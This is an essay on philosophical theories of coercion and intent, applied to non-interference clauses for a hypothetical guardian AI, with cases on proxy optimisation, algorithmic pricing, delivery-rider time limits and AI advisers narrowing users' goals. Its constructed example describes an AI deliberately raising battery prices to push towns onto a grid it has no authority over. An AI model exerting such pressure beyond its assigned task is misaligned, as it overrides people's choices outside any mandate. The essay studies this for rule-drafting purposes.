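# Coercion without intent: when an AI's side effects pressure people's choices

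## Coercion, side effects and clauses against interference

Coercion is getting someone to act, or stopping them, by force or by making the alternatives unacceptable. Maximilian Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into two types. Physical coercion moves or confines a body, as when someone pushes a person to the floor or locks them up. Volitional coercion works through the victim's own choice, as when a robber makes handing over money the only way to stay alive. Coercion matters in law and ethics because it can invalidate consent and usually lessens the coerced person's blame. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation under coercion has not validly consented to it.

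An AI system can affect people's choices without threatening anyone. If it buys up a material that other people need, it changes what they gain or lose by choosing each of their options. Such a change is an incentive effect, and most are too small to matter. An incentive effect is unintended pressure if it is strong enough to change people's choices and the AI did not aim at it, whether or not the AI foresaw it. Someone drafting rules for a powerful AI may want a non-interference clause, which forbids the AI to interfere with people's choices outside its assigned task. The drafter then has to decide whether unintended pressure breaks the clause. Philosophers' definitions of coercion are the natural place to start, though most were written with robbers, employers and states in mind.

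### Nozick's conditions

Most of the modern discussion goes back to an article that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Scott Anderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, reduces Nozick's analysis to six conditions and admits to simplifying a little. P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
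4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

The conditions are worded in terms of preventing an action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Anderson adds that they also cover getting someone to do something, though David Miller would use "coercion" only for that case and treat prevention as a separate concept.

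The first condition requires that P act in order to keep Q from doing A. Conduct that merely has this effect does not meet the condition, even if P expects the effect. Anyone who adopts the six conditions unchanged therefore rules out coercion without intent by definition.

Nozick's own text is more careful about what P must intend, and the course handout *Coercion* (2026) follows it closely. Nozick began from a proposal by the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, which required P to make the threat in order to get Q not to do A. He found this too strong. Suppose a robber threatens to kill his victim unless she pays, and means it, but has also bet that she will refuse. On balance he would rather she did not pay, but if she pays out of fear, he has still coerced her. Nozick therefore required instead that part of P's reason for deciding on the threatened consequence be that it makes doing A worse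 for Q. Under this condition, P does not have to want Q to comply, but must still want to make doing A worse for Q.

The change resolves some hard cases. Suppose an employer announces before a union vote that the plant will close if the union wins. He is making a threat if he would prefer to keep the plant open and commits himself to closing it to frighten the voters. If he would close a unionised plant anyway and speaks only to inform, he is giving a warning, even though the workers face the same closure. The case is disputed when he would close the plant anyway but announces it to deter workers from voting for the union. Under Nozick's test this is a warning, because deterrence is his motive for the announcement, not for the closure. Critics can reply that this makes the line between threat and warning unstable.

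Some theorists who don't follow Nozick also treat coercion as intentional. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, divides theories of coercion into two families. One descends from Nozick and studies how threats alter the costs and benefits of the victim's options. The other, which is older and which Anderson defends, holds that a powerful agent coerces when it uses a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do, whether with handcuffs and prisons or with threats. Both families, he notes, treat coercion as an intentional act of an agent. He leaves out theories, such as Michel Foucault's, that locate coercion in the structure of a society. Kiener reports a weaker requirement in the literature. He writes that almost all theorists require a person or a group, rather than mere circumstances, to do the coercing. This requires an agent but not an intention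 to coerce, since an agent can push up a price without having any aim that concerns the people who pay it.

Read literally, Nozick's second and third conditions exclude nearly everything an AI might do through a market, because buying a commodity doesn't communicate a claim to anyone. Nozick briefly considers a person, P, who makes no threat but arranges things so that bad consequences will obviously follow if Q does A. The teacher who wrote the handout thinks the verdict depends on why P did this. Q can fairly complain of having been forced if P did it to prevent A, but if P had some other reason, he can answer that forcing Q was not what he was doing. The teacher offers no argument for this intuition, but it shows that an appeal to intention can still work without a spoken threat.

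Under the fifth condition of Nozick's account, P coerces Q only if the threat succeeds. If Q defies it, P has at most attempted coercion. Kiener finds that most theorists agree, while a minority look at the coercer's technique instead and count failed attempts too. A rule that forbade an AI only to "coerce" would therefore, on the majority's reading, permit any attempt that failed.

### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen results

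The philosopher Alison Hills explains intention with a trip to the shops. You make a plan to get food, so getting food is your intended end. You intend as a means anything you decide to bring about to get the food, such as driving to the shop. You also expect the trip to wear down your tyres, but you don't go out in order to wear them down, so this result is merely foreseen.

The example also applies to results that affect other people. Suppose the driver takes the last parking space near a doctor's surgery, and a patient who cannot walk far gives up and goes home. The effect on the patient is the same whether or not the driver foresaw or intended it. If she never thought about patients, she did not foresee the result. If she saw the patient's car behind her and parked anyway because she wanted to be near the shop, she foresaw it. If she took the space to make the patient leave, she intended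 it.

A result is intended when the agent wants it as an end or as a means, so that it is part of why the agent chose the action. It is foreseen when the agent predicted it but had other reasons for acting. An agent can intend a result without malice. A dentist who probes a jaw and asks where it hurts, for example, is using pain as a means and may well be sorry about it. The definition does not require an inner life either. For a machine, "aim" can mean only that the result counted in favour of the action when the system ranked its options.

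Moral philosophers have relied heavily on this distinction. According to the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, it is sometimes permissible to cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual example of two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The other attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first and may permit the second.

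Under the doctrine of double effect, lack of intent is never a sufficient excuse. The good must be proportionate to the harm, and on plausible versions of the doctrine the agent must also look for less harmful ways to achieve it. A doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine cannot excuse himself by saying that he foresaw the death but didn't intend it. Anyone who uses the doctrine to defend an AI's side effects must also show that these conditions are met.

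The word "intentionally" is risky in a rule, partly because philosophers disagree about whether it can apply to side effects. Joshua Knobe, in *Side Effect*, describes a chairman who foresees a result of his behaviour and does not care whether it happens. On Alfred Mele's analysis, nobody ever brings about a side effect intentionally; on Michael Bratman's, people sometimes do. Knobe's research also suggests that people are readier to call a result intentional when they think it was bad. A judge who dislikes what an AI has done could therefore, in good faith, read an intention into it. A clause about the AI's reasons for choosing the action leaves such a judge less room to do this.

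### Three kinds of clause

These distinctions yield three kinds of non-interference clause. An intent clause forbids pressure that the AI intends. A foresight clause forbids pressure that the AI predicts. An effects clause forbids any pressure that the AI causes, whether or not the AI intended or predicted it.

Criminal law has long drawn similar distinctions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US state criminal law, a person causes a result purposely if causing it is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. A legislature can also impose absolute liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. Purpose corresponds roughly to the intent clause, knowledge to the foresight clause and absolute liability to the effects clause.

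The Code also defines two lesser grades of fault. A person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. A foresight clause therefore needs a probability threshold, stated as a number or at least in words. An AI that puts the chance of pressure at 40% does not act knowingly in the Code's sense, though it might act recklessly.

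Where the law requires knowledge, the Code provides that purpose also suffices. A foresight clause without such a provision could miss an AI that tries to pressure people by a method it expects to fail four times in five, because the AI intends the pressure but does not expect it to occur.

### A constructed example: ten towns and a power grid

The following case is hypothetical, and its figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. It involves a guardian AI, a very capable system with authority only to prevent certain catastrophes. Ben Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* explored a related but more ambitious idea, a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would hold back runaway progress in machine intelligence, either permanently or until people understood it better. According to the Alignment Forum, the components he suggested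 included an inhibition against acting contrary to supposed human desire, which is a vague kind of non-interference clause.

The guardian AI in the example is allowed to do only one thing, which is to prevent catastrophic failure of a central power grid. Ten nearby towns stay off the grid because running its own supply costs each town 100 a year, while joining would cost it 130. The AI can make the grid safer by buying batteries, but the towns need batteries too, so its purchases make their local supply more expensive. A grid failure would cost 1,000,000 in total.

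| The AI's purchase | Yearly failure risk | Expected yearly loss | Local supply, per town | Joining, per town | The towns' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No batteries | 1.0% | 10,000 | 100 | 130 | All stay local |
| Some batteries | 0.3% | 3,000 | 120 | 130 | All stay local |
| Many batteries | 0.2% | 2,000 | 190 | 130 | All join |

The expected loss is the risk multiplied by the cost of a failure. Moving from some batteries to many cuts the risk by 0.1 of a percentage point, worth 1,000 a year, and raises the towns' combined bill from 1,200 to 1,300. The large purchase is therefore worthwhile overall, leaving aside the price of the batteries, and an AI that considers only failure risk will choose it regardless of the bill. But nobody gave the AI authority over how the towns get their electricity, and after the large purchase none of them still gets it locally.

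The large purchase has three versions, which differ in where the last 0.1 point comes from and in what the AI takes into account.

In the first version, the reduction in risk comes only from the towns joining, perhaps because the grid's operator can then balance their demand. The AI buys the extra batteries to make local supply so expensive that the towns give it up. The batteries do nothing for the grid directly, so if the towns still stayed out, the risk would remain at 0.3%.

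In the second version, the extra batteries themselves reduce the risk to 0.2%, and would do so even if every town stayed local. The AI predicts that the towns will join, but this prediction plays no part in its choice.

In the third version, the batteries alone again reduce the risk of failure, but the AI does not model the towns. It forecasts that risk but not what happens to anyone's electricity bill.

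The pressure in the first version is intended, because the price rise is how the extra batteries get the towns to connect. That makes the price rise part of the AI's means rather than a side effect, even if, as a defender might say, the AI wanted only the connections. In other cases it can be hard to separate a harm that belongs to an agent's means from one that merely accompanies them. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have no agreed solution to it. Even though the pressure here is intended, it would not be coercion under Nozick's conditions, read literally, because the AI has announced nothing to the towns.

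An intent clause forbids the purchase only when the AI makes it to get the towns to join. A foresight clause also forbids it when the AI wants the batteries for their own sake but predicts that the towns will join as a result. An effects clause forbids it even when the AI has no model of the towns. In all three cases, a town that could pay 100 a year for its own supply or 130 to join must now choose between 190 and 130. It pays 30 more a year if it joins and 90 more if it keeps its own supply. It is open to argument whether 190 makes staying local unacceptable or merely expensive. The choice of baseline, the situation with which one compares a town's options to decide whether it is worse off, is also open to argument.

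None of the three clauses applies to the smaller purchase. It raises each town's cost of local supply by 20 a year, to 120, but that is still cheaper than joining, so no town changes its choice.

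## How optimisation puts pressure on people without aiming to

In the third version of the grid example, the guardian AI puts pressure on ten towns that it does not model, although nothing has malfunctioned. Someone drafting a non-interference clause will want to know whether such cases are flukes or to be expected from any system that optimises one quantity hard enough.

### Quantities missing from the goal

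*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the person values. Her utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. A function C represents the limit on resources. It also rises with every attribute, and it must not exceed zero. When C reaches zero, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

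The person cannot write down all L attributes she cares about, so she gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J of them. The robot then changes the state gradually and in the long run raises the proxy as high as the limit on resources allows.

The first theorem is that if the state settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The robot could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes, so the state would not have settled.

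The harm is therefore systematic. An accident could raise or lower the missing attribute, but optimisation only lowers it, because any amount above the floor takes up resources that could raise the proxy. The robot can do this without having any attitude to the attribute or representing it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, since these are the easiest to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and that diversity and well-being start at 7 each. Utility is then 16. As the system moves resources towards the proxy,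 utility rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, and designers who checked then would see an improvement. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, which lowers utility to 14.1, less than at the start. The paper plots a similar rise and fall, and the fall comes whichever two attributes the designers choose.

Ending at the floor is not necessarily a disaster, because the floor might be acceptable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which it is a disaster. First, for any level of utility u, however low, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, the floor of at least one missing attribute must be low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any proxy that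 omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to u or below, or at least keeps returning it there. The theorem also shows that if the sets are not compact, some incomplete proxy avoids this outcome. The sets are compact if, roughly, each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses, with the gain tending to zero.

The theorem about floors applies to outsiders as well as to the person who built the robot. Its proof doesn't use U, so it doesn't matter who values the missing attribute. That attribute could be the affordability of the towns' local supply.

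The key assumption is that every attribute competes with every other for resources. In practice, many things that a guardian AI ignores have nothing to do with batteries, so its purchases wouldn't affect them. An AI with a budget would also stop sooner than the robot in the model. The theorems establish harm under stated conditions, but they don't establish pressure, because nobody in the model chooses anything in response to the robot.

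A goal can also include something it should not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives even a small reward for an instrumental goal, one that is useful only as a step towards something else. In the paper's main example, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays at the instrumental goal for good, because moving on to the real goal would earn one large reward followed by a very long spell that drags down the average. By analogy, a guardian AI that got a little credit for owning batteries, as well as for preventing failures, might keep buying them when the grid no longer needed them. The paper's proof covers one constructed example, so it shows only that this kind of failure is possible.

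Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the robot must hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy, which is the idea behind impact penalties. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, though they admit that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. In the second, the person keeps replacing the proxy with the attributes that matter most to her at that moment. Each small step leaves her better off, provided the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than she can react. But this remedy protects only the person who updates the proxy. The ten towns have no say in what the guardian AI optimises, so frequent corrections by its operators would help them only if the operators considered the towns' interests.

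### Stricter rules and the people who must meet them

People often adapt to an automated decision, and adapting burdens them. Researchers study this as strategic classification. An institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who then change their features, at a cost, to get accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) points out that earlier work took the institution's point of view and asked how to stay accurate when people game the rule. The paper adds a measure of the burden on everyone else. This "social burden" is the minimum cost each qualified person must bear to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people.

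Suppose a bank has 300 applicants for a loan that is worth 100 to each of them. They fall into three groups of 100, in which 40%, 60% and 90% would repay. The bank estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from her credit record. An applicant can raise this estimate by making her record look better, for example by opening extra credit lines. Each percentage point she adds costs her 4 and does not change her real chance of repaying.

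If nobody gamed the rule, the bank would do best to accept everyone with an apparent chance of at least 50%. But people do game it, so everyone in the lowest group spends 40 to climb ten points, and the bank lends to all 300. The bank then raises the threshold to 70%.

| Threshold | 40% group | 60% group | 90% group | Correct decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Spend 40 each, get the loan | Get the loan free | Get the loan free | 190 of 300 | 8.4 |
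| 70% | Would need 120 each, give up | Spend 40 each, get the loan | Get the loan free | 210 of 300 | 37.9 |

Under the stricter threshold, the bank makes 20 more correct decisions. The 60 people in the middle group who were always going to repay used to get the loan without spending anything on their records, but now spend 40 each to improve them. The 40 in the lowest group who would have repaid get no loan. The social burden includes 120 for each of them, although they give up and spend nothing. Total spending on gaming is 4,000 under either threshold, but the stricter one moves it from a group in which most people default to a group in which most repay.

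Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that it takes more money or effort to look like a better prospect and none to look like a worse one. Raising the threshold then never reduces the social burden, and any threshold that makes the institution more accurate than the rule that would be best without gaming also imposes a strictly higher burden. They also find that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

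The higher threshold puts intended pressure on the lowest group and unintended pressure on the middle group. It improves accuracy only because the lowest group gives up, so making the loan too expensive for them is how the bank achieves its aim. The bank gains nothing from the 40 that each person in the middle group spends, and its decisions would be just as accurate if they could meet the threshold without spending anything. An intent clause would therefore cover only the pressure on the lowest group, even though a bank that had read the paper would foresee both.

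Within the model, this is both pressure and harm, because people change what they do and end up worse off. How much of it happens outside the model depends on how people respond, and Milli and colleagues concede that few are likely to respond optimally. But they also report that creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines to raise their scores.

### Prices that punish a rival

The guardian AI pushes up a price while pursuing something else, but a pricing algorithm is built to set prices, so its effect on other firms may not be a side effect. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models two firms that sell similar products. One uses an algorithm that it rarely reprogrammes and that can respond to its rival's price almost at once. The rival changes its price less often and tries only to maximise its profit in the current period. Economists would normally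 expect such a short-sighted rival to make collusion impossible.

In the paper's numerical example, neither firm has any costs, and ordinary competition leads both to charge 1.00. If the rival charges 2.15, the algorithm charges 1.93. If the rival charges any other price p, the algorithm immediately charges (2 + p)/3, which is the most profitable reply to p. The rival's most profitable alternative to 2.15 is 1.14, to which the algorithm replies with 1.05. That earns the rival 0.76, the same as it gets by charging 2.15, so it has no reason to charge anything else.

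| | Algorithmic firm's price | Rival's price | Algorithmic firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coercion by algorithm | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

The figures for coercion describe a limiting case in which the algorithm reacts instantly and the firm stays committed to it indefinitely. The result needs both speed and commitment. With commitment but no speed advantage, the algorithmic firm charges 1.14 and its rival 1.05; with speed but no commitment, the prices are reversed. Less extreme combinations of the two still raise prices. With full commitment, the algorithmic firm earns more than its share of collusive profits once its quick replies cover more than about half of each pricing period.

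The algorithm earns its extra profit by getting the rival to comply with its rule. If the rival ignored the rule and kept charging 1.00, the algorithm would also charge 1.00 and earn the ordinary 0.75. The rival's incentives are part of the firm's optimisation problem, because the firm must choose a pair of target prices from which the rival would not gain by deviating. This matches the version of the grid example in which the AI buys batteries to make the towns join.

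The rival is less clearly a victim. It earns slightly more than under ordinary competition, 0.76 instead of 0.75, and looks badly treated only in comparison with the collusive profit of 1.00. Most of the loss falls on customers, who never deal with the rule. They face prices about twice as high and, by the paper's demand formula, buy 0.98 units in total instead of 1.50. Some of the pressure on them is also a means of drawing them away from the rival. According to Brown and MacKay, the algorithmic firm wants its rival's price above even the collusive level so that customers will switch.

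In one extension in the paper, the rival does not know that it faces an algorithm. It sees only its own prices and profits, and moves its price in whichever direction seems to raise its profits. Whenever it tries a lower price, the algorithm quickly undercuts it, so price cuts seem unprofitable. The rival ends up charging more than the competitive price without having received any threat, so the case fails Nozick's requirement of a communicated claim even though the pressure is deliberate. In a later version of the paper, Brown and MacKay also report simulations in which a rival that uses a learning rule to set its prices quickly reaches the coercive outcome.

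This theory and simulation show only that such coercion is possible, though some of the conditions for it exist. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, used hourly data from five large online retailers and found that firms update their prices at different regular intervals and that the faster ones appear to use automated rules. They also cite Assad and colleagues, who found that prices rose when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms. That is evidence of harm, but something other than the coercion in the model could explain the higher prices.

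Intent is harder to establish when the software works out its own rule. Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on the language model GPT-4 came close to the most profitable collusive prices within 100 rounds, whereas older learning programs typically needed far longer. The customers were simulated, so the experiment shows that language models can produce this kind of pressure in a test market, not that they have harmed anyone. Even if a developer asks such an agent only for profit, its strategy may work only because of how rivals and customers respond.

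### Delivery times in China

The best-documented case of pressure from an optimising system concerns restaurant delivery workers in Chinese cities. Sheehan and Du (2022) reported in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* that two platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, held almost 98% of the market. Both platforms used algorithms to assign orders and set a time limit for each. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published the results of a six-month investigation, available in English as Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020).

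A former manager of a Meituan delivery station told Renwu that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre order was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018 (39 according to Beijing Review). An Ele.me rider in Beijing recalled that the limit for two kilometres dropped from 32 minutes to 30 one day in October 2019. Across the industry, the average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019, though Sixth Tone dates the start of the fall to 2017.

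The riders' own performance helped to shorten the limits. Meituan's system planned deliveries partly from riders' driving speeds, and Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes a vicious cycle in which riders raced to meet a target only to find it lower the next time. One rider in Shanghai reckoned that riding against the traffic saved him five minutes on each delivery. Suppose a lawful trip takes 35 minutes and the limit is 35, but some riders go against the traffic and arrive in 30. If the system learns only from times and speeds, it cannot distinguish these trips from fast lawful ones. It may use them as evidence that the limit was too generous and lower it to 30, which would make riders who obey the law late with every order. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, safety is an attribute missing from the proxy.

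Riders who delivered late got bad reviews, lost pay and were sometimes dismissed. iChongqing cites an industry white paper that put fines for late delivery at 7–15% of riders' monthly income. Riders responded by speeding, running red lights and riding the wrong way. Another rider in Shanghai told Renwu that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. One rider said he saw a bus kill a colleague at a junction and rode on because his own order was late.

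The shorter time limits put pressure on riders, and people died, but it is much harder to say how many of the accidents the limits caused. Shanghai's police recorded 76 injuries and deaths among delivery riders in the first half of 2017, according to The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*. Calculating an accident rate would also require the number of deliveries. Food delivery was growing fast, so accidents could have risen even if the limits had stayed the same. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied riders since 2017, considered shrinking time limits the most important cause. That judgement is informed by fieldwork, but not by a comparison of similar riders under different limits.

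The platforms wanted quick deliveries, and nothing suggests that they saw running red lights as a goal in itself. But they can't easily claim ignorance. The Nation reports that officials in Shanghai and Nanjing met the companies in 2017 to discuss a dramatic rise in accidents among their riders, yet Meituan's time limit for three kilometres fell again the following year. The software was not solely responsible. On three occasions the station manager had received instructions to speed up, and in Chuang's summary of the investigation, a supervisor at Ele.me admitted that staff stepped in to make conditions harder. If the limit on some order was too short for any lawful trip, one could argue that unlawful riding had become part of the means, which is the problem of closeness again. A foresight clause would avoid that argument and, if official warnings count as a prediction, would have applied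 from 2017 at the latest.

Meituan responded to the article within a day by giving riders eight minutes of flexible time. Ele.me invited customers to say they were willing to wait a little longer, which many people saw as passing the problem to customers. In July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to replace the "strictest algorithm" for setting and judging deliveries with a "moderate algorithm" that would balance several factors and loosen time limits. A draft regulation on recommendation algorithms followed a month later, with a vaguer provision on pay and rest. Both companies then had to describe their systems in a public registry. In its entry, Meituan says it calculates four possible delivery times and shows the customer the longest. But Sheehan and Du report that police detained riders who tried to organise strikes. The EU has since addressed algorithmic management in its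 Platform Work Directive.

These measures applied regardless of what the platforms intended, but they did not resolve the problem. In December 2024 Meituan promised to replace fines for lateness with a points system by the end of 2025, as TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024) reported. In September 2025 Ele.me signed an agreement with riders to phase out the penalties, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late*. By October Meituan was testing the change in more than 30 cities and Ele.me was running its own trials, and China Daily found riders divided about them. That December, China's market regulator issued a national standard for the industry, partly to protect riders better. The standard is only recommended, but Cheng (2025), in *New rules for food delivery sector*, notes that the main platforms promised to follow it.

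In the summer of 2026 the platforms began adding the time a rider waits at red lights to the limit for each order, using live data from the traffic authorities. Meituan had previously estimated these waits from old data and predictions, which were less precise for e-bikes. The platforms also calculate arrival times for customers from an average speed of no more than 15 kilometres an hour. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports trials in several cities, and Meituan expects to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year. The same article still describes a penalty for late riders, so the pressure has eased but not disappeared. Riders no longer lose time by waiting at red lights, but they may still gain some by riding too fast between them.

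### Doing what people say they want

In the cases so far, the system mostly put pressure on people it did not serve. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI can also wear down its own users' agency while doing exactly what they intend. Agency here means, roughly, the supply of worthwhile goals that a person will be able to achieve in the future.

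Mitelut and colleagues start from the fact that human intentions have causes, and an AI's advice can be one of them. An AI that succeeds whenever people approve of its suggestions will do better if people are predictable. Over time, they expect such a system to simplify people's goals, because that is easier than solving their increasingly complicated problems. It can do this without seeking power or deceiving anyone. Users may not object, because a person can lose most of her control and still feel in control. Feedback from people who haven't noticed the loss will not correct it.

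Most people intend to keep their options open, but Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI serving those intentions would not necessarily protect their options, because people cannot judge what a complicated action will do to their future choices. They want agency to be a separate term in the AI's objective, with an extra penalty for each goal that a person loses, so that a large gain in one goal cannot make up for the loss of another. Their answer is reasonable if it is easier for advanced systems to narrow people's goals. They argue that it will be, but their simulations are too simple to test the claim.

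In one simulation, a person chooses at random among four options. The first always gives a reward of 1, and the others give 4 with a probability of 25%, 10 with a probability of 10%, and 100 with a probability of 1%. All four are worth the same on average, so the person has no reason to prefer any of them. An AI watches 10,000 choices and estimates the value of each option from recent results. Averaged over ten runs, it rates the four options as the best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. The AI has no influence on the choices, so nobody loses anything. The simulation shows only that an honest adviser with correct information can develop favourites by chance.

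In a second set-up, the values of the four options drift at random, and the person keeps choosing all four about equally often. An AI is then added that recommends whichever option it currently rates highest and nudges that option's value upwards. The nudge is only 1/200 as large as the random influences, but by the end of the run the person chooses almost nothing else. The person's choices still narrow, though less, if the AI has only the starting values and never updates them.

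Such a small nudge matters because it is always in the same direction. Suppose each step moves an option's value up or down by 1 at random. Most of these moves cancel out, and after 10,000 steps the value is typically about 100 away from where it began. A constant nudge of 0.005 at each step adds up to 50 over the same period. Once one option is ahead, the AI favours it more consistently, and that option's lead grows.

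The model therefore produces a loss of options largely because its rules let the AI reinforce whichever option is ahead. The simulation shows that such a loss is possible, but it doesn't show whether real advice works this way, whether other influences on people counteract it, or whether real people are pressured or harmed. The mechanism also differs from the one in the grid example, where the towns want local electricity as much as before but it costs them more. The simulated person comes to value three of her options less, and a clause that covered only whether options had become more expensive might not detect the problem.

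As a fix, Mitelut and colleagues also tried a hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option. The person's choices then stayed more varied, though the researchers themselves call this result trivial. An intent clause would not have helped the person, because the AI never aimed to take any option away.

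## Measuring how far a person's options have changed

The towns have to show that the guardian AI made their options worse before anyone asks what it intended. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, starts from the idea that P coerces Q only if P changes the actions open to Q and this leaves Q considerably worse off than in some relevant baseline situation. A judge therefore has to decide which situation is the baseline and how large a loss counts as considerable.

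### Statistical and moral baselines

Nozick classed a proposal as a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than in the normal or expected course of events, and as an offer otherwise. "Expected" can mean what normally happens or what ought to happen, and Kiener distinguishes these as the statistical and moral baselines. The two usually agree. People don't normally shoot someone for keeping her wallet, and they ought not to, so a robber's demand is a threat by either baseline.

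Nozick gives an example in which the statistical and moral baselines lead to different conclusions. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a disagreeable task. This is an offer against the statistical baseline, because the slave can now avoid a beating he would otherwise have suffered, but it is a threat against the moral baseline, because nobody should beat the slave or own him in the first place.

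When the baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so the proposal is a threat. In Nozick's other example, a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 one day demands a disagreeable task as well. The addict prefers the usual arrangement to the morally required one, in which he gets no drug, so this demand is also a threat.

The slave case also shows a weakness in the statistical baseline, which comes to include earlier interference. Suppose the guardian AI keeps its batteries for five years, so 190 becomes the normal cost of local supply. It then offers to release enough of them to lower the cost to 150 if the towns let it control their meters. Compared with the 190 the towns are used to, that is an improvement of 40.

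The statistical baseline also makes ordinary price rises count as threats. The course handout on Nozick describes a shop that has sold bread for 10 lira all year and then raises the price well above inflation. The new price may be unfair, but it is hard to see as a threat. Zimmerman agrees, at least where the customer can get a better price elsewhere. He would compare the seller's proposal with what she could do for herself without it, regardless of what the seller used to charge.

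A moral baseline avoids both problems but requires a prior judgement about rights. Zimmerman objects that if we must show that an employer wrongs his workers before we can show that he coerces them, the finding of coercion adds little to the case against him. In a dispute about a non-interference clause, the towns would have to prove that they were entitled to cheap batteries, which people usually are not.

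### The island employer

Zimmerman wants to explain what is wrong with the slave owner's proposal without appealing to rights. He accepts that the proposal is an offer, but argues that an offer is coercive if the person making it prevents the recipient from being in another feasible situation that the recipient would strongly prefer. For the slave, that situation is freedom.

Zimmerman illustrates the idea with an island that has two factories, both with much worse jobs than the mainland. The owner of one factory kidnaps a worker, abandons him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him a job. The other owner had nothing to do with the kidnapping but makes the same offer. Either job is better than starving. Zimmerman holds that the kidnapper coerces the worker, while the other owner at most exploits him. The baseline for the kidnapper's offer is the choice of mainland jobs the worker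 would still have if he hadn't been kidnapped. Without the other owner, the worker would still be stranded.

Alexander, in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers*, objects that this makes every offer coercive. Even an employer who paid him $10,000 a week to teach would be preventing him from writing cheques on the employer's bank account, which he would strongly prefer to teaching. Zimmerman, in *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, answers that a coercer must stop people from making or getting something better on their own, not just from taking what the coercer already has. If the stranded worker starts to build a boat from unowned material and the second factory owner has it smashed, that owner now coerces him too. In another variant, the owner expects an escape attempt and quickly acquires all the unowned boat-building material on the island.

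The last variant is close to the grid example. The guardian AI bought the batteries, and without it the towns would have kept supplying themselves for 100 a year. Alexander had suggested testing whether Q would have had the better situation in a world without P, and Zimmerman accepts this test with qualifications, one of which concerns monopolies. Someone who quietly corners the market in penicillin and charges a patient an outrageous price coerces her, but if an accident destroyed all the penicillin except what they already owned, charging her the same price would be exploitation and not coercion.

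Zimmerman's account fits this case imperfectly, because his employer both closes off the alternative and makes the offer. The guardian AI sells nothing, and the grid's operator charges the 130 for joining. If the operator had no part in the purchase, it resembles the second factory owner before he touched the boat, the guardian resembles a kidnapper without a factory, and neither has made a coercive offer. The baseline still measures what the purchase did to the towns, but a drafter who borrows it should drop the requirement of an offer. Zimmerman came to think that circumstances can force people to accept a wage even when no identifiable agent coerces them.

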